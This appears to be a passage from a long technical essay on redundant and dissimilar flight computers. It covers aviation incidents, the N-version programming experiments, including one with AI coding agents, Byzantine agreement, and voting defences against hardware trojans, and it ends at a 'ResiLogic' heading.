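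NASA had tried to rule out this sort of interference. According to an account published by the NASA Office of Logic Design, a backup was acceptable only if it in no way degraded the primary system's reliability or performance. Garman reports that people within the project still argued about whether the whole system was more reliable than it would have been if the primary program had matured alone. He adds that almost everyone working on the primary software felt more comfortable with the backup there.

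On September 30, 1981, the crew of the second Shuttle flight was simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four primary computers froze. Orr (2015) explains in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* that two engines had failed about a second apart, and the second failure restarted a routine that was still running from the first. The program then jumped to unrelated code and got stuck. The crew switched to the backup after 10 seconds, and it worked. The software on the first flight had contained the same error.

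Orr, who helped to test the primary software, also describes an error that the backup could not have corrected. It was present on 24 missions, up to and including Challenger's last flight in 1986, though it did not cause the loss of the shuttle. If engines had failed at a particular moment during an abort, the primary program could have left the control jets with no path for their fuel. Engaging the backup afterward would not have restored the path, because the backup replaces the primary program's calculations but does not undo what that program has already done to the valves.

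### Wrong data from a sensor unit

On August 1, 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth when it pitched up without any command from the pilots. It climbed to about 41,000 feet and slowed until the stall warning sounded. The crew disconnected the autopilot, regained control and returned to Perth.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), which measures the airplane's motion and sends the data to the flight computers. One of the unit's six accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When another failed during the 2005 flight, a software error let the unit start using the first one again, and it sent false accelerations to the flight computers and the autopilot.

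The unit should have handled the hardware failures, which were ordinary, but its software had a serious fault. Having three kinds of processor in the flight computers did not help, because they all worked correctly on the wrong numbers. Comparing the unit's acceleration readings with those from a separate standby unit seems to have limited the pitch-up but did not prevent it. The software error took effect only when a second accelerometer failed, so years of normal service had not exposed it. US regulators ordered airlines to change the unit's software.

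Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had three such units. On October 7, 2008, it was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the investigators' early account, quoted in Cousot (2009), a fault in the first unit disconnected the autopilot, and the crew flew manually for nearly all the rest of the flight. The unit then sent brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The primary computers responded as if the airplane were about to stall and pushed the nose down twice. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

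With three sensor units, the computers should have been able to reject one bad reading. The primary computers' software compared the angle-of-attack values, and when one was far from the others, it used an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB found that this worked for a single spike or a lasting error, but if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the software could accept the false value. Airbus's analysis of the design had not fully considered repeated spikes from one unit.

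The trigger was therefore a faulty sensor unit, but a gap in the primary computers' algorithm turned the fault into a dive. All three primary computers had the same algorithm, so having three didn't help. Different programs in the command and monitor lanes did not prevent the dive either. The secondary computers, which had a different design, could have flown the airplane, but they would take over only after the primary computers disconnected. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

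### When a whole type of computer fails

Two failures in service give the clearest evidence for Airbus's use of two types of computer. Traverse and colleagues report that an A320 lost both ELACs when its air conditioning failed and the computers overheated. A batch of ELACs contained a component that could not tolerate its full specified temperature range. The SECs did not have this weakness and took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled the logic in all three primary computers. The secondary computers kept the aircraft controllable, and a reset restored the primary ones.

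In both cases, a hardware fault affected every computer of one type, and more copies of the same computer would have been vulnerable too. The SECs were not the A320's only protection against a crash, because it also had mechanical links to the rudder and stabilizer. Without the SECs, though, the crew would have had to rely on those surfaces until an ELAC recovered.

At other times, the secondary computers take over fewer functions. On June 14, 2020, all three primary computers on a China Airlines A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei. Ashmore and colleagues report that the airplane lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

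Taiwan's investigators traced the failure to the comparison between the computers' command and monitor lanes. The lanes were processing a rudder order slightly out of step, and when the difference exceeded the limit, the check disconnected all three primary computers in quick succession. The computers were not calculating a dangerous order, so a protection against wrong commands shut down working computers. The secondary computers still let the pilots steer, but they could not restore all the functions that had depended on the primary ones.

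### The A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the crew. It diverted to Tampa, where several people went to the hospital. On November 28, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive that named an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. The agency warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the airplane's structure.

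Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A particle from the sun can flip a bit in a chip's memory without damaging the chip. About 6,000 airplanes needed a fix, and EASA barred them from flying after a November 29 deadline until they had it, except for flights to a maintenance base. Most airplanes needed to return to an earlier version of the ELAC software, but some older ones needed different hardware.

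The failure appears to have started with a hardware error, and the software version determined how well the computer handled it. Neither the directive nor Airbus's announcement explained how a wrong command got past the monitor lane. The system did recover, as EASA noted that the autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of altitude was brief. But a different type of computer helps only once the faulty one stops controlling the elevator. The aircraft were recalled even though they had SECs, because the ELAC normally controls the elevators and its error could do damage before a handover.

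### What a good safety record can show

Airbus fly-by-wire airplanes had flown more than 40 million hours by the time of the 2006 paper. Suppose none of those hours included a catastrophic failure of the flight computers. At a steady rate of λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. For 40 million hours, that is about 75 failures per billion hours.

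Flying 40 million hours without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate was below 75 per billion hours, but the regulators' target for a catastrophic condition is one per billion. An airplane with a failure rate ten times the target would have a 67% chance of reaching 40 million hours without a failure. The China Airlines landing exposed a weakness that had stayed hidden for a long time. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the software involved had completed more than 8.7 million flights without any other report of the problem.

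The Shuttle's record is much shorter. Orr cites a NASA estimate that the first flight had a 1 in 600 risk of a software error during ascent causing a catastrophe the crew could not survive by ejecting. Even if all 135 flights had carried that risk, there would have been about an 80% chance of no such loss. No crew ever engaged the backup in flight, so the flight record cannot show how well it would have worked. It also does not show that the primary program was free of dangerous errors. Orr counts more than 300 errors that were in the program at the time of the Challenger accident and that engineers found over the next 25 years, though most were not life-threatening.

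Even a much longer record would not isolate the effect of dissimilarity. Airbus also uses strict development rules, extensive testing, physical separation and mechanical or electrical backups, and there is no fleet of otherwise identical airplanes with only one type of computer for comparison. Individual incidents are better evidence because investigators can work out what would have happened next. When the ELACs overheated, a different design helped in a way that more copies of the same one probably would not have. But such cases are few, and the published ones come from the company that chose the design.

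Ashmore and colleagues conclude from the A320 and the 777 that engineers cannot rely on design diversity to protect against shared software failures. They point out that Airbus treats it as an extra precaution, that Boeing achieved only a limited amount of it, and that neither company claimed a measured benefit. Their conclusion is about software, whereas the two Airbus cases in which one type replaced the other involved faulty components. The benefit in those cases is hard to dispute, but two cases are too few to calculate a failure rate.

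## Do independently built designs fail independently?

Independently built designs usually do not fail independently. Teams that build to the same specification without talking to one another produce designs that fail on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Most of the evidence comes from software, because researchers can collect dozens of versions of a program much more cheaply than dozens of processors.

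The method under test was N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Boeing planned to use it for the 777 but later dropped its separate software teams. N teams write the same program separately, the system runs all N versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is the product of their individual chances, so two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs would fail together once in a million. Some advocates expected voting to improve reliability so much that each version would need less testing.

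### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

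The researchers gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or got any of its 241 output values wrong.

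The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed just under 1% of the tests, and the average was 702 failures per million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

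The excess was even greater for larger groups. The published failure rates imply that three or more independent versions would fail together on fewer than one of the million tests. Three or more did so on 704 tests, and eight versions failed together on two of those.

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed on the same tests. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of them too. The Irvine program failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

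Voting still made the system about 19 times more reliable on average. Across all 2,925 possible trios, two or more members failed together on an average of about 37 tests per million, against 702 failures for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure for trios would have been about 1 per million, an improvement of more than 600 times. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

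### Shared mistakes, and different mistakes that coincide

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but more than one student handled only one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

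The researchers thought the students had misunderstood some geometry and numerical analysis. They didn't blame the specification, whose ambiguities had already been exposed in an earlier experiment. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found a second cause of shared failures that is harder to guard against. Some programs failed on the same inputs even though their errors were quite different and sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Certain unusual inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, so programmers may mishandle them in different places. A search for identical bugs would miss these errors. The paper concluded that minor changes to the way the teams worked would not do much to prevent such failures.

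### What the critics said

Avizienis, who worked at UCLA, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected to the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly complained that the experiment had not used N-version programming properly. Avizienis called it a "casual programming process" and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

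The critics also pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail together. They added that the UCLA group had never tested for independence, and that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which may have left the programs little room to differ.

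Knight and Leveson have the better argument on this point, because their critics predicted a different result without measuring it. A NASA group that included Kelly did measure it, collecting 20 programs from four universities with a method close to the UCLA one. According to the reply, the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected independence.

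The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and students wrote them. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. They advised delaying its use in critical systems if the reliability analysis had assumed independence. They doubted that professionals would do better, since an Irvine participant with more than ten years' experience had made faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a Virginia student with no experience.

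### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen even if the teams never influence one another. Their argument defines the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the share of programs that fail on it, out of all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification.

1. Pick a program at random and an input at random. The chance of failure, p, is the average of θ(x) over all the inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs.
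2. Now pick two programs independently and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Average that over the inputs to get the chance that both fail on a random input. The average of a square is always the square of the average plus the variance, so

both fail = p² + variance of θ

Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives only the p² term and omits the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Independence would therefore require a program to be as likely to fail on the most routine input as on the strangest one, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unreasonable to expect in most applications.

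Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version fails on the other 99%. Each version then fails with probability p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or on one input in ten thousand, which is 100 times as often. Because versions fail only on hard inputs, the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1 when the first has failed.

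For a trio, the voting formula 3q² − 2q³ still holds, but only within the hard inputs, where q is 0.1. The trio fails on 2.8% of those inputs, or 280 times per million inputs overall. A single version fails 1,000 times per million, so voting reduces failures by a factor of 3.6. If failures were independent across all inputs, the trio would fail about 3 times per million.

Adding versions helps here, unlike in the beta-factor model. Going from three versions to five cuts failures from 280 per million to about 86, because most versions still get each hard input right. But the improvement is slow. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on an average of two in 10,000 inputs. Five such versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen were needed with the range of input difficulty they assumed. If some inputs cause more than half of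 all versions to fail, adding versions makes the vote on those inputs worse, because the majority is usually wrong.

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their distributions of difficulty, because estimating θ for a real project would require writing more versions than the project could afford. Littlewood and colleagues say that the model explains why failures coincide but gives no reliability figure for a particular system.

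### Making the designs differ on purpose

The teams in that model all draw on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and an input that is hard under one may be easy under the other. The same averaging gives

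both fail = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance measures whether the two methods find the same inputs hard, and unlike a variance it can be negative. In the earlier example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, the versions fail together 100 times per million, as before. If half of each set is shared, they fail together 50 times per million. If the sets overlap only by chance, they fail together once per million, as independence would predict, and if the sets don't overlap at all, they never fail together. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee's figure is the worst case when the covariance stays positive.

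So deliberately different designs can fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but only if the differences change which inputs are hard. The formula does not show which differences do this. A new programming language may change little if the difficulty lies in the geometry. The A320's two types of flight computer have different specifications and control laws, which seem more likely to separate the hard cases, though nobody has measured the covariance.

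Small differences in the inputs can also help, even with identical copies of a program. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem fault-tolerant computers, which ran the same software on two machines that were not in exact step. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many of the bugs appeared only in a precise internal state that the two machines did not share. This method is unreliable against other kinds of bug. When researchers reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of the inputs that had made them fail, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

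### Duplicated circuits

The same reasoning applies to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends a 1987 model by Hughes in which a component's chance of failing varies with its environment. In this model, components of the same design fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the same harsh conditions affect all of them, as heat did the A320's ELACs. Components of deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

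Two copies of a circuit that check each other miss an error when both produce the same wrong output. An engineer can measure the pair's diversity by assuming a particular fault in each copy and calculating the share of inputs on which the copies do not produce the same wrong output. A score of 1 means the comparison catches every error those two faults can cause.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when its two input bits differ and 0 when they are the same. If a fault holds the output at 0, the circuit is wrong for 01 and 10, which are half of its four possible inputs. Two identical copies with this fault give the same wrong answers, so the score is 0.5. The second copy could instead be built from simpler gates, so that it outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and the bits are not both 1. If a fault makes the "at least one" part always true, this copy is wrong only for 00. The two copies are then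 never wrong on the same input, and the score is 1. But if the fault holds the second copy's final output at 0, it is also wrong for 01 and 10, and the score is 0.5, the same as for identical copies.

A score for the whole design is an average over pairs of faults, weighted by how likely each pair is. The score works for faults an engineer can list, such as a broken wire or a gate stuck at one value. It is much less informative about an undiscovered design error or a change chosen by an attacker, because neither has a probability to use as a weight. Listing the fault pairs in a chip with billions of transistors is also impractical, although engineers can score small blocks of it.

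### Versions written by AI models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI as an inexpensive source of diversity. They gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI models with tools for writing and running code. They used 23 models from several developers and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

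Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 tests. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. This comparison understates the problem because one very poor program accounts for most of the 115. Among the 17 Rust programs, which exclude it, two or more failed together on 419 tests, compared with an expected 5.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too big when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from different companies. The same part of the problem stayed hard when the language and the model changed, and in that case Littlewood and Miller's formula shows no gain from changing them.

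Ron and colleagues stress a more hopeful result, that voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Their counts add up exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 tests. In that case, a random program has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake, and a random trio has a 31% chance of including at least two programs that contain it, so voting hardly helped against the most important error. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387.

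The study is a preprint that covers one specification, with only one attempt for each combination of model, agent and language. The specification has been public for 40 years, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it, and the paper lists shared training data as a confounding factor. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain. The finding that the programs share errors is more reliable, because programs that people wrote for the same problem also shared errors.

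### What a designer can claim

| Experiment | Versions | One version | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students at Virginia and Irvine | 27 | 702 | 37 | 1 |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | about 6,000 | about 200 | about 100 or less |
| AI coding agents | 48 | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

*Average failures per million tests. The last column follows from the published failure rates.*

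Voting helped in all three experiments, but less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The shortfall ranged from a factor of about 2 to a factor of about 400, and nobody could have predicted those factors from the failure rates of the single versions. Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of showed an improvement on average. In one of these, which used professional programmers, the second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone.

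They argue that a diverse system's reliability should be measured by testing the whole system. About 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If two versions each passed such a test, multiplying their failure rates would suggest that they fail together no more than once in a million demands. Supporting that figure directly would take about 4.6 million failure-free tests of the pair. Direct testing is feasible for modest targets. Engineers completed such testing on the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, for which the target was one failure in 10,000 demands.

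Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that independently built designs fail independently at rates as low as an airliner's target of one failure in a billion hours. They also conclude that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

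## Does voting still work when a chip has been sabotaged?

Voting works against a sabotaged chip if the attacker controls fewer than half of the lanes, cannot tamper with the voter, and cannot make the unsabotaged lanes work from different inputs. Under these conditions, a three-lane computer can tolerate one sabotaged lane, whatever that lane does. If the attacker controls two lanes, the attacker can outvote the third.

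### Counting lanes instead of failures

The experiments with separately written programs measured how often versions fail together by accident. Those rates are of little use for predicting the effect of sabotage, because an attacker can arrange for lanes to fail together. Whether voting still works depends on how many lanes the attacker can reach and whether the attacker can make their errors match.

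Outvoting f sabotaged lanes takes at least f + 1 sound ones, so a system needs at least 2f + 1 lanes in total, or three lanes to tolerate one sabotaged lane and five to tolerate two.

Every lane in a redundant computer receives the same inputs, so a single input can set off trojans in several lanes at once, even if the lanes don't communicate with one another. The attacker can decide in advance what wrong answer those lanes will give.

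How closely the wrong answers must match depends on the voting method. Under exact-match voting, two sabotaged lanes have to send identical wrong values to outvote the sound lane. If their values differ, no two lanes agree, and the voter has to stop or pick a value without a majority, so the attacker can still shut the system down. Under middle-value voting, which the 777 uses between its flight computers, the two lanes only have to be wrong in the same direction. If the sound lane calculates 5.0 degrees and the sabotaged lanes send 12.0 and 15.0, the voter selects 12.0.

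A single sabotaged lane can do much less, because the middle value then stays within the range of the two sound ones.

### What it costs to reach a majority

Using processors from different makers can make sabotage harder, because an attacker would have to influence several designs, factories or supply chains. Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, who worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, make this argument for off-the-shelf processors in *Hardware Trojan Resistant Computation using Heterogeneous COTS Processors* (2013). They add that trojans would need to be more complex to defeat such a system, and that the extra circuitry would make them easier to find. They did not test this claim, which seems weakest for trojans that respond to the same input with an answer fixed in advance, since those might need little extra circuitry.

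The cost argument also depends on which makers the buyer mixes. Suppose that planting a trojan costs an attacker 10 units of effort at maker A, 4 at maker B and 3 at maker C. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| System | Cheapest way to force a wrong answer | Cheapest way to force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Three chips from maker A | 10 | 10 |
| One chip from each maker, majority vote | 7 (B and C) | 7 (B and C) |
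| One chip from each maker, any disagreement stops the system | 17 (all three) | 3 (C alone) |

Under majority voting, the attacker can ignore the best-protected maker and corrupt the other two. In this example, the mixed system is easier to sabotage than three chips from maker A. If every maker took 10 units to corrupt, mixing makers would double the total needed to 20. So mixing helps most when the makers are about equally hard to corrupt, or when the buyer cannot tell which is weak.

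Suppose the buyer cannot tell which makers are compromised, and each has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A system with one maker then has a 10% chance of being fully under the attacker's control. With three makers and majority voting, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. A single compromised maker hardly affects a majority vote, but it matters much more if any disagreement stops the system, or if the attacker wants to steal secrets instead of changing answers.

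These calculations treat the makers as separate, but they often share suppliers. If two of three chip designs come from the same foundry, an insider there may be able to tamper with chips in a majority of the lanes. The attacker still has to design a different change for each chip, but only has to gain access once. Rival chips can also contain the same licensed circuit block. Most chip designers rely on a few companies' design software, and a program written for several processors may still be built with one compiler or delivered through one update system.

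Shared inputs are another weakness. An attacker can corrupt a sensor or shared memory without touching any of the processors, and so deliberately cause the kind of failure that a faulty sensor unit caused on the Malaysia Airlines 777 in 2005.

A single voter is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it can ignore the lanes' outputs. A designer can make the voter simple enough to inspect thoroughly and have a trusted factory build it. Alternatively, each lane can do its own voting, which removes the single voter.

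### How one clock can defeat three

SIFT, the NASA aircraft computer from the 1970s, had no central voter. Wensley and colleagues designed it for planned fuel-saving airliners that would be less stable than existing ones and need computers to fly safely. They used off-the-shelf minicomputers as the main processors and needed special hardware only for the buses and their interfaces.

Each processor did its own voting, so a processor that voted incorrectly spoiled only its own results, which the others then outvoted. A supervising program identified faulty processors and moved their tasks to healthy ones. This program also ran on several processors, which voted on its decisions.

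For this to work, the processors had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another, so they had to correct their clocks regularly. In the traditional method, each of three processors reads all three clocks and sets its own to the middle value. Wensley and colleagues showed that one faulty clock can defeat this method.

Suppose clock A is 10 microseconds ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. When A reads C, it gets a value 20 microseconds ahead of B. When B reads C, it gets a value 10 microseconds behind B. Measured against B's clock, the readings are:

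- A has 0, 10 and 20. The middle value is 10, its own time, so A makes no correction.
- B has −10, 0 and 10. The middle value is 0, its own time, so B makes no correction either.

Both good clocks follow the procedure but keep drifting apart until the system fails. This can happen without malice, because two slightly different detectors can register a degraded pulse at different times.

Wensley and colleagues report that no procedure can solve this problem for three clocks if the faulty one can behave in any way. They devised a procedure that works for four clocks with one faulty, and more generally for N clocks with M faulty if N is greater than 3M.

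### Byzantine agreement

The clock problem is an example of a Byzantine fault, in which a unit gives different answers to different receivers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport generalized the clock problem to processors that can only exchange messages in pairs in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In a note on the paper, Lamport writes that people working on SIFT had formulated the problem before he joined them. The name came later, from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Lamport writes in a note on that paper that he wanted a memorable story to draw attention to the problem.

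Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, set two conditions for a unit that sends a value to several others:

1. All the sound receivers must settle on the same value.
2. If the sender is sound, that value must be the one it sent.

Majority voting depends on both conditions. Working processors produce the same output only if they receive the same input, and an input usually comes from one physical source, such as a sensor. If a faulty sensor sends 4.0 to one processor and 9.0 to another, the processors will disagree even though both are working correctly.

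Processors have to compare the inputs they received, even when they are all connected to the same wire. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sender can put out a marginal signal, which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1.

#### Why three units are not enough

Suppose a sensor unit S sends a reading to processors A and B. A receives 5.0, but B reports to A that S sent 9.0. A cannot tell which of the other two units is faulty.

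If B is faulty, the second condition requires A to use 5.0, because S did send 5.0. A receives the same messages if S is the faulty unit, so it must use 5.0 then too. By the same reasoning, B must use 9.0 whenever S sends it 9.0. So if S is faulty and sends 5.0 to A and 9.0 to B, the two sound processors use different values, which violates the first condition.

Accepting approximate agreement does not help. Lamport and colleagues prove that three units cannot guarantee even that their values will be close together.

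#### How four units succeed

Now add a third processor, C. The four units can tolerate any one faulty unit with this procedure:

1. S sends its reading to A, B and C.
2. Each processor tells the other two what it received.
3. Each processor takes the middle of the three values it now has.

| Faulty unit | What happens | A has | B has | C has | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor C | S sends 5.0 to all; C reports 9.0 to A and 1.0 to B | 5.0, 5.0, 9.0 | 5.0, 5.0, 1.0 | (faulty) | A and B use 5.0 |
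| Sensor unit S | S sends 4.0 to A, 5.0 to B and 9.0 to C | 4.0, 5.0, 9.0 | 4.0, 5.0, 9.0 | 4.0, 5.0, 9.0 | All use 5.0 |

When C is faulty, A and B each have two correct copies, so C's false report cannot change the result. When S is faulty, the three processors accurately report what they received, so they all end up with the same three values.

In the second case, 5.0 may be far from the true reading. The procedure ensures that the processors work from the same input, but not that the input is correct. Lamport and colleagues say the system also needs several separate sensors to ensure that.

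#### The general rule

Tolerating f faulty units takes at least 3f + 1 units. The proof starts from the fact that three units cannot tolerate one faulty unit. Suppose a procedure let six units tolerate two faulty ones. Three units could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One faulty unit would corrupt at most two simulated units, which the procedure could tolerate, so three units could tolerate one faulty unit, which is impossible. The same argument rules out nine units with three faulty, and so on.

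The number of messages in Lamport and colleagues' procedure also grows quickly, because processors must pass on reports of other processors' reports. Agreeing on one value takes 9 messages for four processors with one faulty, 156 for seven with two faulty, and 3,609 for ten with three faulty. Later algorithms need far fewer.

Fewer units are needed if each one signs its messages in a way that nobody else can forge. If S sends a signed 5.0 to A and a signed 9.0 to B, the two processors can exchange the signed messages, see that S sent conflicting values, and both use the same default value. With signatures, units can agree on an input however many of them are faulty. But they still have to vote on results, and the sound units must outnumber the faulty ones. Tolerating f faulty units therefore takes at least 2f + 1 units, the same figure Lamport gives for signed messages in his note on the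 1980 paper.

#### What the rule means for sabotage

The theorem assumes nothing about how faulty units behave. They may cooperate and choose the most damaging messages, so the theorem fits sabotage better than the reliability formulas do. But it applies only if the number of faulty units stays within the limit, and a trojan in a shared design can affect every unit at once. Wensley and colleagues assumed that hardware faults in SIFT's processors would be uncorrelated, but faults caused by such a trojan would be correlated.

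A buyer worried about a dishonest maker should therefore count each maker's share of the units. Without signatures, each maker must supply less than a third of the units, so tolerating one dishonest maker takes at least four makers. With signatures, three are enough. On the 777, each type of processor accounts for three of the nine lanes, exactly a third. If those lanes had to agree through unsigned messages, a malicious processor type would have one lane too many to be tolerated. Boeing's shared buses make it harder to send conflicting messages, but do not rule out a marginal signal.

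Signatures also have to be trustworthy. If all the units sign messages with the same sabotaged circuit, an attacker may be able to forge every unit's signature.

### SAFER PATH

In *SAFER PATH*, Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby (2012) used voting to defend against hardware trojans. They assumed that any processor might contain an undetected trojan that could activate at any time and do anything. They did not try to protect against trojans in memory or against malicious software.

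One design puts a small trusted circuit between a pool of untrusted processors and the memory. Three processors, called a bank, run the same program at the same time. Whenever they try to read or write memory, the trusted circuit compares their requests and carries out only those that at least two of them make, so a sabotaged processor cannot reach the memory on its own. The design also moves the program from one bank to another so that no processor sees all of the data.

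The plan was for independent companies to design the processors to the same specification, using different tools, and for separate factories to make them. The prototype instead used 30 identical copies of the Leon3 processor, in ten banks of three, on a single FPGA (a chip that users can configure to act as other circuits). Beaumont and colleagues argue that the test of the architecture is still valid because the diversity is only there to prevent identical trojans.

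They tested it by making processors misbehave. The results match the majority rule:

- When one processor in a bank made a different memory request from the other two, the program continued correctly.
- When two made the same wrong request, the trusted circuit carried it out.
- When all three made different requests, the system reset itself.
- When they reset one processor during a program, the other two kept going.

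According to the paper, the architecture enforces whatever the majority does, whether or not it is correct. The designers ran the tests themselves and imposed the misbehavior on the processors. Nobody outside the team tried to defeat the system, and the paper does not report a test with a trojan hidden in a processor.

Voting did not slow the program down, although it used three processors to do the work of one. Switching between banks slowed it considerably, and an encryption test with 44 switches took about 2.3 times as long. The trusted circuit needed about 14% as much logic as a single processor when it managed one bank, and about 44% when it managed all ten. Its smaller size makes it much easier to inspect than a processor, but somebody still has to design and manufacture it securely. In the prototype, it was on the same FPGA as the untrusted processors, so a trojan in the FPGA could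 have affected both.

#### Adding different processors

In their 2013 design, Beaumont and colleagues replaced the identical processors with three types that had different instruction sets and ran different machine code. They were concerned that processors with the same interface might still be vulnerable to the same trojan, especially if somebody inserted it after manufacture.

Different processors reach the same step at different times, so each processor put its requests in a "message box", and the trusted circuit waited for the others to catch up before voting. Every version of the program had to make its requests in the same order. On the 777, by comparison, the lanes vote on the flight commands they calculate, not on each access to memory.

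The team tested the design with a pool of 12 processors in four sets of three, running a program that found every prime number below 5,000. The program took 732 seconds on the slowest processor type working alone and 1,436 seconds with the three types voting. Most of the delay came from the voted memory accesses, about 200 for each line of the program. Switching between sets added no noticeable time. The group always ran at the speed of its slowest member.

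The prototype required all three processors to agree and halted if any misbehaved. That makes it much harder to force a wrong answer, but one sabotaged processor can stop the system. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that protecting against shutdowns would require a different voting method. They also built a remote-desktop program to show that the design could handle a more complex application. The designers did the testing themselves, and all three processor types were again on one FPGA. The experiment therefore showed that different processors can work together, but it did not measure how much harder they are to sabotage.

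### ResiLogic

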